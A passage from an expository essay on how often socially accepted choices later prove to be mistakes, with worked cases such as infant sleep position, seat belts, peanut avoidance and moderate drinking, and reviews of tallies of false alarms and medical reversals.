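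- Describe the choice narrowly, including who does it and how much. "Drinking" is too broad to be right or wrong.
- Copy out the grounds that people gave at the time. Someone who already knows the ending will be tempted to improve them.
- Give each choice a code for a stated date. Smoking was a missed mistake in 1950 and a vindicated label by 2000, and a list that mixes the two dates will count it twice.

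The historian can then code each label as vindicated, overturned or unsettled. A label that lacks support but has not been refuted is unsettled. Labels that were right for the wrong reasons, such as those used in the early campaign against cigarettes, count as vindicated but need a separate mark.

Missed mistakes belong on a second list, which needs its own source. Old advice books are useful because they record what respectable people recommended as well as what they condemned. For *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005), Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues searched two medical libraries for books and pamphlets from 1940 to 2002 that mentioned how a healthy baby should sleep, and found 83. One researcher copied each passage without its publication date, and another classified the advice. Someone else independently classified a third of the texts and agreed every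 time.

### Putting babies to sleep on their fronts

In 1944 a New York pathologist named Abramson reported that two-thirds of the babies who had died of apparent suffocation were lying face down, although most babies then slept in other positions. Health officials briefly campaigned against front sleeping. In 1945 a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets or a rubber sheet, and found that only the rubber sheet lowered the oxygen in the air they breathed. He also objected that talk of suffocation made parents feel guilty.

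Woolley had cast doubt on Abramson's explanation, but babies could still be dying more often on their fronts for some other reason. By the mid-1950s, advice was shifting towards front sleeping. In the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care*, Benjamin Spock recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs, but in 1956 he recommended putting them on their fronts. He later explained that a baby on his back was more likely to choke if he vomited, and might flatten the side of his head. From 1954 to 1988, a substantial share of the books that Gilbert and colleagues found favoured front sleeping.

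Parents who followed the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts had some reason to be pleased. Babies sleep longer in that position and have rounder heads. But they probably sleep longer because they are harder to rouse, and that may be part of the danger. Researchers have found no clear evidence that babies on their backs inhale more vomit.

Two case-control studies, published in 1965 and 1970, compared babies who had died of *sudden infant death syndrome* (SIDS), a sudden death that doctors cannot explain, with healthy babies. Pooling them gives an odds ratio of 2.93 for sleeping on the front rather than the back. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 7.47, so the size of the danger was very uncertain, but chance alone was an unlikely explanation. Nobody pooled the studies at the time, and nobody published another study of sleeping position until 1986, although several researchers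 had collected data. One American study found that 85% of SIDS victims had been lying on their fronts. Its author claimed that this was normal for babies in the area but gave no figures for other babies.

It is debatable whether the evidence was sufficient in 1970. Comparing sleeping on the front with all other positions, including the side, shows no statistically significant difference until 1986. Sleeping on the side is slightly worse than sleeping on the back, so combining the two hides some of the harm of sleeping on the front. A coder could defend either date, and the choice changes the delay by sixteen years. Gilbert and colleagues accept that doctors in 1970 might have wanted more proof, but argue that a proper review would at least have prompted them to look for it.

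Official advice also distorted estimates of how dangerous front sleeping was. Suppose that front sleeping triples any baby's risk, and that families who ignore official advice have twice the risk of other families to begin with. Let 1 be the risk for a baby who sleeps on its back in a family that follows advice. When doctors recommend the front, babies in families that follow the advice have a risk of 3, and babies in families that ignore it and use the back have a risk of 2, so front sleeping looks only 1.5 times as dangerous. When doctors recommend the back, the risks are 1 for families that follow the advice and 6 for those that ignore it, so front sleeping looks six times as dangerous. In the actual studies, the pooled odds ratio also rose, from 2.95 before the advice changed to 6.91 afterwards. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect, though they note that biased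 reporting by parents could also have contributed.

Britain started its "Back to Sleep" campaign in late 1991, and the American Academy of Pediatrics first advised against front sleeping in 1992, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians. SIDS rates fell by 50 to 70% in many countries. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that England and Wales had 11,000 excess deaths between 1974 and 1991, assuming that the rate could always have been as low as it was in the year after the British campaign. They attribute at least 50,000 more deaths in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia to the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts. These estimates are crude. The British campaign also told parents not to smoke near babies or let them overheat, so the change in sleeping position may not explain the whole fall. But the fall was so large and quick in so many countries that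 most of it is hard to explain any other way.

Putting babies to sleep on their fronts was a missed mistake in 1975, and a worse one than smoking in one respect, because experts were recommending it. It has been labelled a mistake since 1992, and that label has been vindicated. Spock's warning to parents that putting a baby on his back was dangerous is an overturned label, because he was wrong. Ding, Peng and colleagues (2024) note in *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* that a fifth of American mothers still do not put their young babies to sleep on their backs.

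### Driving without a seat belt

Most motorists in 1960 drove without a seat belt, and many cars had none. A few American doctors fitted lap belts to their own cars in the 1930s and urged manufacturers to do the same. Volvo introduced the modern belt, which crosses the chest as well as the lap, in 1959. In 1967 its designer, Nils Bohlin, reported on about 28,000 Swedish crashes. People without belts died even at low speeds, but nobody wearing the new belt died at less than about 60 miles per hour.

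Bohlin worked for the company that made the belts, and people who wear them may also be more careful drivers. Later researchers dealt with the second problem by comparing two people in the same car in the same crash, one belted and one not. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration now estimates that a lap-and-shoulder belt reduces the risk of death for someone in the front of a car by about 45%. Going without one therefore multiplies the risk by 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8.

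That is a small relative risk compared with that for smoking and lung cancer, and the danger on any one trip is tiny. Suppose an unbelted trip carries a 1 in 5 million chance of death. Someone who makes 40,000 such trips in his life has a 1 in 125 chance of dying on one, and a belt would cut this to about 1 in 227. Most people would take a few seconds per trip for that reduction, but they make the trips one at a time, and nearly all end safely. Some drivers also feared that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car. This can happen, but such crashes are rare, and a driver whose belt has kept him conscious has a better chance of climbing out.

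The Australian state of Victoria required drivers to wear seat belts in 1970, Britain in 1983, and New York, the first American state to do so, in 1984. All three had access to the same research, so the evidence cannot explain why Victoria acted three years after Bohlin's report and the others took sixteen or seventeen. In the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore a belt, compared with about nine in ten today. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people in safer cars drive more recklessly, which puts pedestrians at risk. If he was right, the laws saved fewer lives than their supporters claimed, but it would still be a mistake for a passenger not to wear a belt.

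Going without a belt in 1960 was a missed mistake. The later label is a vindicated one.

### Heavy drinking in pregnancy, and sunbeds

Nineteenth-century temperance campaigners warned that drink damaged unborn children. In 1899 William Sullivan, a prison doctor in Liverpool, reported that alcoholic women lost more of their babies than their sober female relatives did. But campaigners also claimed that a father who was drunk at conception would have feeble-minded children. After Prohibition ended, American doctors tended to dismiss the good evidence along with the bad. A French team described 127 damaged children of alcoholic parents in 1968. In 1973 Kenneth Jones and David Smith, working in Seattle, named the condition fetal alcohol syndrome, and in 1981 the US Surgeon General advised pregnant women not to drink.

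The old label on heavy drinking in pregnancy therefore proved correct, though some of the reasons for it were wrong. An occasional glass of wine needs its own entry, because the evidence of harm at that level is much weaker. Official advice does not make this distinction. BeverageDaily's *US drinking guidelines revamped in dramatic shift* (2026) quotes the current American guidelines, which tell pregnant women to avoid alcohol completely. That caution can be sensible even if the label on very light drinking is unsettled.

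In 1992, the World Health Organization's cancer agency judged that sunbeds probably cause cancer. Pooled studies later found about 75% more melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, among people who had first used them before age 35. In 2009 the agency moved sunbeds into its top category, alongside tobacco. The category reflects the strength of the evidence, so sunbeds aren't necessarily as dangerous as cigarettes. Brazil banned cosmetic sunbeds that year, but many countries still let adults use them. The warnings were about ultraviolet light from the start, and later evidence supported that explanation.

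### Keeping peanuts from infants

In 1998 British health officials advised that babies from families with allergies should not eat peanuts until they were three, according to *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*. American guidelines gave similar advice in 2000. The advice sounded sensible because peanut allergy can kill and was becoming more common, and a baby who never eats peanuts cannot react to eating them.

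Studies of infants on restricted diets repeatedly failed to show that avoidance prevented allergies, so officials withdrew the advice to avoid peanuts in about 2008. At that point a coder should have labeled the case unsettled, because nobody had shown that feeding peanuts to infants early was safe.

A comparison between countries suggested that the advice might do harm. Jewish children in Britain were ten times as likely to develop peanut allergy as Israeli children of similar ancestry. British babies typically ate no peanuts in their first year, while Israeli babies usually started at about seven months. But the two countries differ in many other ways, so Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment known as LEAP, reported in *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*.

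They looked for British infants between 4 and 11 months old who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. A skin-prick test showed which babies were already reacting to peanut, and the researchers excluded 76 with the strongest reactions. They then assigned 640 others at random either to avoid peanuts until the age of five or to eat at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week, usually in a puffed maize snack called Bamba. At five, nearly all the children ate peanut under supervision to find out whether they were allergic. The combined figures come from *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*:

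| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five, avoided peanuts | Allergic at five, ate peanuts |
|---|---|---|
| **No reaction** | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| **Mild reaction** | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| **All infants** | 17.2% | 3.2% |

Avoiding peanuts made the allergy about five times as likely. Put another way, feeding peanuts to seven of these babies prevented one case.

The parents knew which group their child was in, but this is unlikely to have produced the result. Any child with signs of a possible allergy took a test in which neither the family nor the staff knew whether the child was eating peanut or a placebo. To check that families had followed instructions, the researchers measured peanut in dust from the children's beds and found about 22 times as much in the group that ate it. Seven babies in that group reacted to peanut at the start and had to stop, but Du Toit and colleagues still counted them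 with the peanut eaters, which if anything made eating peanuts look worse. Nobody died, and the two groups had similar numbers of serious medical problems. *Prevention of Food Allergy* reports that the protection lasted after the children had gone a year without peanuts.

The trial overturned the label for the infants the advice was meant to protect, except those who already had strong reactions. It did not measure how many allergies the advice had caused. *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* reports that the allergy affected 0.4% of American children in 1999 and about 2% in 2010. The advice may have caused some of this rise, but officials issued it because the allergy was already becoming more common.

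### Moderate drinking

Informed people still disagree about whether a drink or two a day is harmful, though hardly anyone doubts that heavy drinking is. From 1990 the US dietary guidelines defined moderation as up to two drinks a day for men and one for women, according to the trade website Distillery Trail. Many studies had found that moderate drinkers lived longer than non-drinkers. Critics replied that some non-drinkers had quit because they were already ill, which would make abstaining look unhealthy.

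Healio's *How safe is it to drink alcohol?* (2025) describes two reviews for the latest American guidelines that reached opposite conclusions. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine found with moderate certainty that moderate drinkers had a lower risk of death than non-drinkers. A report for a committee of the US health department found that even small amounts of alcohol increased the risk.

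The government's January 2026 guidelines advise Americans to "consume less alcohol for better overall health" but no longer give a number of drinks. KFF's *New Federal Guidelines for Alcohol Use* (2026) noted that this change came while alcohol deaths were still well above pre-pandemic levels. AASLD, the American association of liver specialists, objected to the loss of clear limits. In June, the researchers behind the health department's report published it independently, and ABC News' *US guidelines didn't feature drinking risks found in gov't commissioned study* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. The official who had led the work accused the government of sidelining it, which the government denied, and a congressional committee called the study "fraught with bias". The researchers agreed that drinking less is better, but wanted the guidelines to advise drinkers to have at most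 one drink a day.

In December 2026 a Swedish study complicated matters again. It followed 81,598 middle-aged and older adults for up to 28 years, during which 47,101 of them died. To avoid the problem of sick people who had stopped drinking, the researchers compared everyone with very light drinkers instead of with non-drinkers. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Boven het drinkadvies en toch minder sterfte?* gives the results:

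| Alcohol per week | Death rate compared with very light drinkers |
|---|---|
| **1 to 25 grams (very light)** | Comparison group |
| **25 to 100 grams** | 21% lower |
| **100 to 200 grams** | 22% lower |
| **200 grams or more** | 10% lower |
| **Never drank** | 10% lower |
| **Gave up drinking** | No clear difference |

A standard Swedish drink contains 12 grams of alcohol, so the very light drinkers had about two a week at most. They did worse than people who drank ten times as much and worse than people who had never drunk. It seems unlikely that two drinks a week is more dangerous than both none and twenty, so the group probably included people who had cut down because they were ill, or who drank more than they admitted. If so, the new comparison group had much the same defect as the old one.

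The same figures give moderate drinkers a ratio of 0.79 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.88, relative to people who never drank, so the apparent benefit shrinks from 21% to 12%. The heaviest drinkers have about the same overall death rate as people who never drank, even though they died of liver disease at almost three times the rate of very light drinkers. Heavy drinking looked much worse among people whose habits stayed the same for years, with 58 extra deaths per 1,000 people over 16 years, while moderate drinkers had 21 fewer.

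The 12% could be a real benefit, or moderate drinkers could be richer and healthier to begin with. John Holmes, a professor of alcohol policy at Sheffield, thought the study's attempt to reduce bias was good, but he also pointed to research that uses inherited differences in how much people drink. Illness cannot change a person's genes, so sick people cutting down on alcohol is less likely to distort these comparisons. They have generally found little sign that moderate drinking protects anyone.

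In the Swedish study, people who had never drunk were 15% less likely to die of cancer than very light drinkers. Alcohol & Cancer's *Swedish study finds lower cancer mortality among people who never drank* (2026), from a campaigning website, points out that the study counted deaths rather than new cases and combined all types of cancer, so it does little to weaken the evidence that alcohol causes several types. The World Health Organization maintains that no level of drinking is safe, as Hindustan Times' *Drinking more alcohol linked to lower death in new Swedish study* notes. That could be true of cancer even if a drink a day did lower the overall risk of death.

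Whether to label moderate drinking a mistake is unsettled, and changes in official advice are a poor guide. The American government dropped its numerical limits on drinking while its own reviewers were still contradicting each other.

### Labels that faded away

People abandoned other labels without a famous trial. Teachers in many countries forced left-handed children to write with their right hands until well into the twentieth century, though writing with the left hand does no harm. Eighteenth-century moralists warned that novels would corrupt young women, whereas parents now worry that their children don't read enough of them. Nobody can say exactly when either label was refuted, which is one reason people forget such cases when they make lists.

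### The cases in a table

The table below illustrates the coding. Its cases were chosen because they are well known or instructive, so the share of vindicated labels among them can't be used as a base rate. The delay is the number of years from the decisive evidence to the change of norm, and many of the dates are debatable. For smoking, counting from 1957 instead of 1950 would halve the delay.

| Choice | First warning | Decisive evidence | Change of norm | Years of delay | Code |
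|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smoking** | 1912, on lung cancer | 1950 | 1964 | 14 | Missed mistake in 1950, vindicated later |
| **Driving after several drinks** | 1904 | 1964 | 1967 in Britain | 3 | Missed mistake in 1960, vindicated later |
| **Putting babies to sleep on their fronts** | 1944 | 1970 or 1986 | 1991 in Britain | 21 or 5 | Missed mistake in 1975, vindicated later |
| **Going without a seat belt** | 1930s | 1967 | 1970 in Victoria, 1983 in Britain, 1984 in New York | 3, 16 or 17 | Missed mistake in 1960, vindicated later |
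| **Heavy drinking in pregnancy** | 19th century | 1973 | 1981 in the United States | 8 | Vindicated, partly for the wrong reasons |
| **Using sunbeds** | 1992 or earlier | 2009 | 2009 in Brazil, incomplete elsewhere | 0 in Brazil | Vindicated |
| **Feeding peanuts to at-risk infants** | 1998 | 2015 | About 2008, when officials withdrew the warning | None, as the warning went 7 years before the trial | Overturned |
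| **Having a drink or two a day** | 19th century | None yet | Still changing in 2026 | Not applicable | Unsettled |
| **Writing with the left hand** | Before 1900 | No single study | During the 20th century | Unknown | Overturned |
| **Reading novels** | 18th century | No single study | By the 20th century | Unknown | Overturned |

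## Counting how often such judgments prove right

A *base rate* is the share of cases of a given kind that turn out a certain way. Here, it would be the share of judgments calling an accepted choice a mistake that prove right. A few researchers have published tallies that might supply this figure, but most counted warnings about chemicals, medicines and machines rather than habits like smoking, and they scored the cases by very different rules.

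### Thirty-one public alarms

In 1977 Edward Lawless published a book about technologies that had caused public controversy. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University later checked whether the warnings in 31 of those cases, all from 1948 to 1971, had proved true. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in the magazine *Resources* of Mazur's book of the same name, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. The valid warnings included one about thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, and the false alarms included one about cranberries that growers had treated with a weedkiller suspected of causing cancer.

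Mazur used old cases because scientists had learned more about them since 1977, and opinion on many had changed. The old cases were also useful because Lawless had listed them while many of their outcomes were still unknown, so he could hardly have chosen them for how they turned out.

Eighteen out of 31 is 58%, but 31 is a small number. If the cases were drawn at random from a large pool of similar warnings, the 95% interval for the share of valid warnings in that pool would run from about 41% to 74%. Mazur's count therefore doesn't even show that such warnings are right more often than wrong.

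They were not a random sample either. Lawless collected controversies, so he left out warnings that people accepted immediately or soon forgot. If, for example, the same period also produced 100 warnings that people accepted without dispute, 90 of them correct, the overall share of valid warnings would be 108 out of 131, or 82%. If it instead produced 100 warnings that were soon forgotten, 90 of them wrong, the share would be 28 out of 131, or 21%. Nobody knows how many warnings of either kind there were.

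Mazur also found that valid warnings tended to look different from mistaken ones early on, so 58% is not the chance that any particular warning is right.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a set of case studies about dangers that governments had been slow to act on. The editors had also asked industry for examples of governments taking precautions that proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, describes a proper search for such cases. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner first reported that search in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007).

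They searched books, articles and websites for claims of over-regulation, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and compiled a list of 88 alleged false alarms. They then checked each one against the reports of international scientific panels or, if no such report existed, against national reviews and journal articles.

To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence must have given "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. Counting the verdicts in their full list gives these totals:

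| Verdict | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real risk** | 28 | 32% | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| **Undecided** | 32 | 36% | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| **No government acted on the alarm** | 11 | 13% | MMR vaccine and autism |
| **Critics considered only part of the risk** | 7 | 8% | Nuclear power |
| **Reducing one risk would raise another** | 6 | 7% | Nitrites, which prevent botulism in bacon but can form carcinogens |
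| **False alarm** | 4 | 5% | Saccharin |

Only one of the four false alarms, saccharin, concerned an everyday personal choice. The sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American packets had to carry a warning. Scientists later concluded that the process that causes the cancer in rats does not occur in people.

The most expensive false alarm began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. They had a new strain of swine flu resembling the flu that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Researchers believed that major epidemics came every eleven years and that deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy, so an outbreak seemed due on both counts. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, but swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter. About 40 million people were vaccinated before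 officials suspended the programme because some had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December there were reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths.

The other two false alarms concerned food production. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture expected a corn disease to destroy much of the harvest again, so it arranged for farmers to plant more, but the disease did much less damage the second time. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and they withheld approval from irradiated food for years. An international review in 1981 found such food safe to eat.

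Hansen and Tickner argue that officials could not have known in advance that swine flu would fail to return, or that saccharin harmed only rats. That is a fair defence of the officials, but it doesn't change a count of how often warnings prove true, because a sensible warning can still be wrong.

### Why four in 88 is not an error rate

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments missed. Their count of false alarms cannot support this comparison, because they did not count missed dangers by the same method. The agency's earlier case studies could not provide a comparable count, since the editors had chosen them as examples of governments acting too late.

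The share of warnings that are false could be lower or higher than the 5% suggested by four false alarms in 88 cases. Most of the 88 came from a few critics who were collecting examples of overreaction, so the list leaves out warnings that nobody disputed. If governments had acted on 1,000 warnings and only these four were false, the error rate would be 0.4%. But critics may also have overlooked many dull false alarms, which would raise the rate.

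Counting only cases in which a government acted also excludes some of the best-known scares. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of twelve children that suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Vaccination rates fell in Britain, but several large studies then found no link, and ten of the original authors withdrew their support for the finding. Health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout, so the scare does not count as a regulatory false alarm.

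Under the coding rule suggested earlier, a mistake label counts only if a government, a leading professional body or most popular manuals backed it. The claim that parents should refuse MMR had no such backing, so the rule leaves it out. Someone who wants to know how far to trust official warnings can reasonably ignore it. But a parent who read the claim in a newspaper in 1998 needed to know how often newspaper scares are true, and a count for that purpose should include MMR.

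Requiring high confidence that there was no harm also lowers the number. Proving something safe is much harder than showing it might be dangerous. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer. Under such a standard, a false alarm can stay undecided for decades. The case of mobile phones was undecided when Hansen and Tickner wrote, but in 2024 a review for the World Health Organization concluded that they probably do not cause brain cancer.

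The same 88 cases give very different results under other rules:

| Rule | False | Cases counted | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use Hansen and Tickner's definition** | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| **Leave out the undecided cases** | 4 | 56 | 7% |
| **Count only real risks and false alarms** | 4 | 32 | 13% |
| **Also count the alarms that governments ignored as false** | 15 | 43 | 35% |
| **Count everything except the real risks as false** | 60 | 88 | 68% |

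The fourth rule is probably too strict, because governments can ignore true warnings. Those 11 cases include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that led to thousands of injury lawsuits. The last rule is even stricter because it counts every undecided case as a false alarm.

Even 68% might be too low if some of the 28 "real" risks were not real. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the original article's criteria counted many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts and doubtful statistical associations as proven causes. The list of real risks does look uneven, since it includes second-hand smoke and damage to the ozone layer but also monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators still permit. If half of the 28 belonged among the undecided cases, the third rule in the table would give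 4 false alarms out of 18, or 22%.

Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could try.

### The case that most scares are unfounded

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky checked a series of environmental and health alarms in the 1990s and thought many of them badly exaggerated. Lieberman and Kwon took the same view in the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997). They said they had chosen scares that attracted wide attention and had since run their course, and had left out breast implants because that argument was still going on.

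Critics complained that people too readily assumed a substance would cause cancer in humans because enormous doses caused it in laboratory rodents. They were right about saccharin. They also pointed out that public attention and money are limited, so a scare over a trace of some chemical may distract people from real dangers such as cigarettes.

Their best argument is that a risk can be real and still be too small to matter. Hansen and Tickner mostly asked whether a danger existed, but someone deciding whether to give up a favourite food needs to know how big it is. Suppose eating the food for life has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a fatal cancer. In a country of 300 million people who all eat it, about 30 will die from it, yet most people could sensibly ignore the risk.

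The two sides could disagree even when they looked at the same facts, as they did over acid rain. Wildavsky and others held that it posed little or no threat to American forests. In 1996 a federal research programme reported that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid rain had harmed some very sensitive ones, particularly spruce and fir at high altitude. That damage contradicted Wildavsky's view, which was roughly right for the typical American forest, and led Hansen and Tickner to call acid rain a real risk.

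The revised edition of Lieberman and Kwon's review listed 27 main scares, of which 26 also appear on Hansen and Tickner's list. The American Council on Science and Health considered all 26 unfounded. Hansen and Tickner accepted only one of them (4%), saccharin, as a regulatory false alarm. They called six real risks and eight undecided, and put the remaining eleven in their other categories.

Neither figure is a base rate. Lieberman and Kwon set out to collect scares they believed were unfounded, so all their cases were bound to be unfounded. A scare can also end because people lose interest, without anyone refuting it.

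Hansen and Tickner suspect that some claims of false alarm came from companies trying to create doubt about whether their products were harmful. The tobacco companies certainly did this. But a company with a bad motive can still be right that a particular chemical is harmless, so each case needs its own evidence.

### Accepted treatments that failed when tested

Medicine is one of the few fields where researchers can count something like missed mistakes, because doctors write down what they recommend and researchers sometimes test a treatment years after it became standard. A *medical reversal* occurs when such a test finds that the treatment is no better than doing less, or than what doctors did before.

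Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, read every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established practice:

| Result | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversed the practice** | 146 | 40% |
| **Reaffirmed it** | 138 | 38% |
| **Inconclusive** | 79 | 22% |

If one ignores the inconclusive results, slightly more than half of the tests went against the established practice.

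*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to 3,017 randomised trials. It reported that 13% of all the trials were reversals, but 1,373 of them tested new practices, which could not be reversed. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the share is 24%, still well below 40%. The later review covered three journals instead of one, continued to 2017 and included only randomised trials, and any of these differences could help explain the gap.

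The later team also looked for *systematic reviews*, which combine all the good studies on a question. These reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive about 109. The team found no review for the other 78. Counting only the confirmed reversals lowers the share to 209 out of 1,644, or 13%.

Some of the reversed practices were very common. Doctors prescribed stroke patients long compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not, while the stockings caused more injuries and other side effects. Adults on a weight-loss programme lost an average of 3.5 kg over two years with a wearable fitness tracker and 5.9 kg without one.

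Other reversals are less secure, because a trial that finds no clear benefit may have missed a real one. One trial assigned about 161,000 British women to yearly mammograms from around the age of 40 or to ordinary care. After ten years, the women offered mammograms had a 17% lower risk of dying from breast cancer, but the 95% interval ran from 34% lower to 4% higher. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted this result as a reversal of American advice to screen women in their forties. But in 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors, recommended a mammogram every two years from age 40, so a historian would now have to code the reversal itself as doubtful.

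A missed mistake has to do serious harm, so a reversed practice may not count as one. Some of the failed treatments were useless rather than harmful in themselves, though a useless operation still exposes the patient to the risks of surgery.

Some reversals look more like cases where a choice was called a mistake and that judgment was later overturned. American health officials had recommended gloves and gowns to stop resistant bacteria spreading in hospitals, and staff in some intensive care units wore them for all contact with patients, which implied that touching a patient without them was a mistake. In a trial in 20 units, half required gloves and gowns for every contact, and this made no clear difference to how many patients picked up the bacteria. Adding all 396 reversals to a list of harmful accepted choices would therefore confuse wrongly accepting a choice with wrongly calling one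 a mistake.

### Why the tested treatments are not typical

The website Science-Based Medicine presents reversal studies as one way to judge how far to trust current medical practice. They are useful for this, but they do not show that 40% of what doctors do is worthless.

Trials are expensive, so researchers tend to run them when they have some reason for doubt. Nobody randomly assigns patients with broken legs to have the bone set or left alone. If medicine consisted of 200 doubtful practices, 40% of which do not work, and 800 solid ones, 5% of which do not, there would be 80 failures among the doubtful practices and 40 among the solid ones, or 12% of the total. Researchers who tested 80 of the doubtful practices and 20 of the solid ones would expect to find 32 failures in the first group and 1 in the second, a failure rate of 33%. That is nearly three times the true rate, even if every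 trial is perfect.

Leading journals may add to the problem by preferring surprising results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that editors' choices could have affected their list. The bias could also go the other way if people who profit from a weak treatment keep it from being tested, but doubts about a treatment probably influence what researchers study more.

Medical treatments also differ from ordinary habits in why they were adopted. A treatment becomes established because doctors believe it helps patients, whereas nobody introduced cigarettes or driving home drunk to improve health. The failure rate of medical treatments is therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary habits have unrecognized harms, and no count described here measures that.

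### Psychiatric and moral labels

All of these counts also leave out psychiatric diagnoses and moral condemnation, which produced several of the most famous overturned labels. Until 1973, for example, the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. Combining Mazur's 58% with a few such cases would give a figure with no clear meaning.

A historian could start with the first edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, published in 1952. The historian would list every diagnosis that consisted mainly of unusual conduct or desires, including the boring ones that people forget, and then record what psychiatrists think of each today.

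Moral labels would be harder to score. Doctors can check a Victorian preacher's claim that masturbation causes insanity, but no experiment will show that he was wrong to call it sinful. A historian who codes that label as overturned is reporting that opinion changed. It is probably fairest to split such a label into its factual and moral parts and score only the factual one.

### Scoring with hindsight

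Anyone judging whether an old warning was right must rely on current beliefs, some of which will be wrong. In 1975, a careful historian might have counted Spock's mistaken warning against putting babies to sleep on their backs as correct, because paediatricians agreed with him.

These errors distort a count more when society was nearly always right, or nearly always wrong, so such a count deserves more suspicion than one near the middle. If a tenth of Mazur's verdicts in each direction were wrong, 1.8 of his valid warnings would be false and 1.3 of his false ones would be valid, so the number of valid warnings would fall only from 18 to 17.5. But if a historian had found 95 valid warnings out of 100, the same error rate would remove 9.5 and restore only 0.5, leaving 86.

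Unsettled cases are not a random selection either, and this causes a different problem. A large danger such as smoking eventually becomes obvious, while researchers can study a small or imaginary one for decades without settling the question. A historian who drops unsettled cases will therefore tend to lose the small risks and false alarms and keep the disasters. It is safer to calculate the result twice, counting all the unsettled cases first as vindicated and then as overturned, even though the range can be very wide.

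### Counting cases or counting lives

All these tallies give each case equal weight, regardless of how much harm was involved. Saccharin and second-hand smoke count as one case each, although the saccharin warning mostly inconvenienced people who liked the sweetener, while second-hand smoke kills over a million people a year.

Counting deaths instead would make missed mistakes look far worse than overturned labels. The American swine flu programme was linked to at least six deaths, whereas Gilbert and colleagues attributed tens of thousands of deaths to the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts. But deaths are a poor measure of the damage that overturned labels do. Forcing left-handed children to use their right hands made many of them miserable, though it probably caused no deaths.

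It is better to keep the frequency of errors separate from their cost and combine the two when making a decision. A National Academies report describes how Talbot Page did this in 1978 for environmental risks. One needs the probability of each error and the cost of each. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is true, *H* the harm from ignoring a true warning, and *C* the cost of obeying a false one. Obeying is the better bet if

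*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If ignoring a true warning would be nine times as bad as obeying a false one, it makes sense to obey whenever *p* is above 10%. Mazur's whole interval, from 41% to 74%, is above that, so his uncertainty wouldn't affect the decision. It would if the two mistakes were equally bad, because the threshold would then be 50%, which is inside the interval.

The formula treats a warning as either true or false. The National Academies report notes that actual problems are seldom so clear-cut, since substances differ in how strongly they cause cancer. For small risks, a reader should also use a smaller *H*.

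### Choosing what to compare

A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which someone takes a base rate. A mother who heard in 2000 that her baby should not eat peanuts could have used health warnings in general, official advice about food, or official advice about feeding infants. If she had thought of peanut avoidance as an untested medical practice, she might have used the reversal studies. Each class would have given her a different base rate, and she could not have worked out which class to use from the rates alone.

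Past cases in a narrower class resemble the new case more closely, but there are fewer of them, so the estimated rate is less precise. If three out of four earlier warnings about infant feeding had proved right, the rate would be 75%, but the 95% interval would run from about 30% to 95%.

People can also choose a class to suit their conclusion. Someone who dislikes a new warning about alcohol can compare it with Victorian moral panics, and someone who likes it can compare it with the warnings about tobacco. The best protection against this is to choose the class before looking up its record, and to try two or three reasonable classes to see whether the decision changes.

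### What past errors can prove

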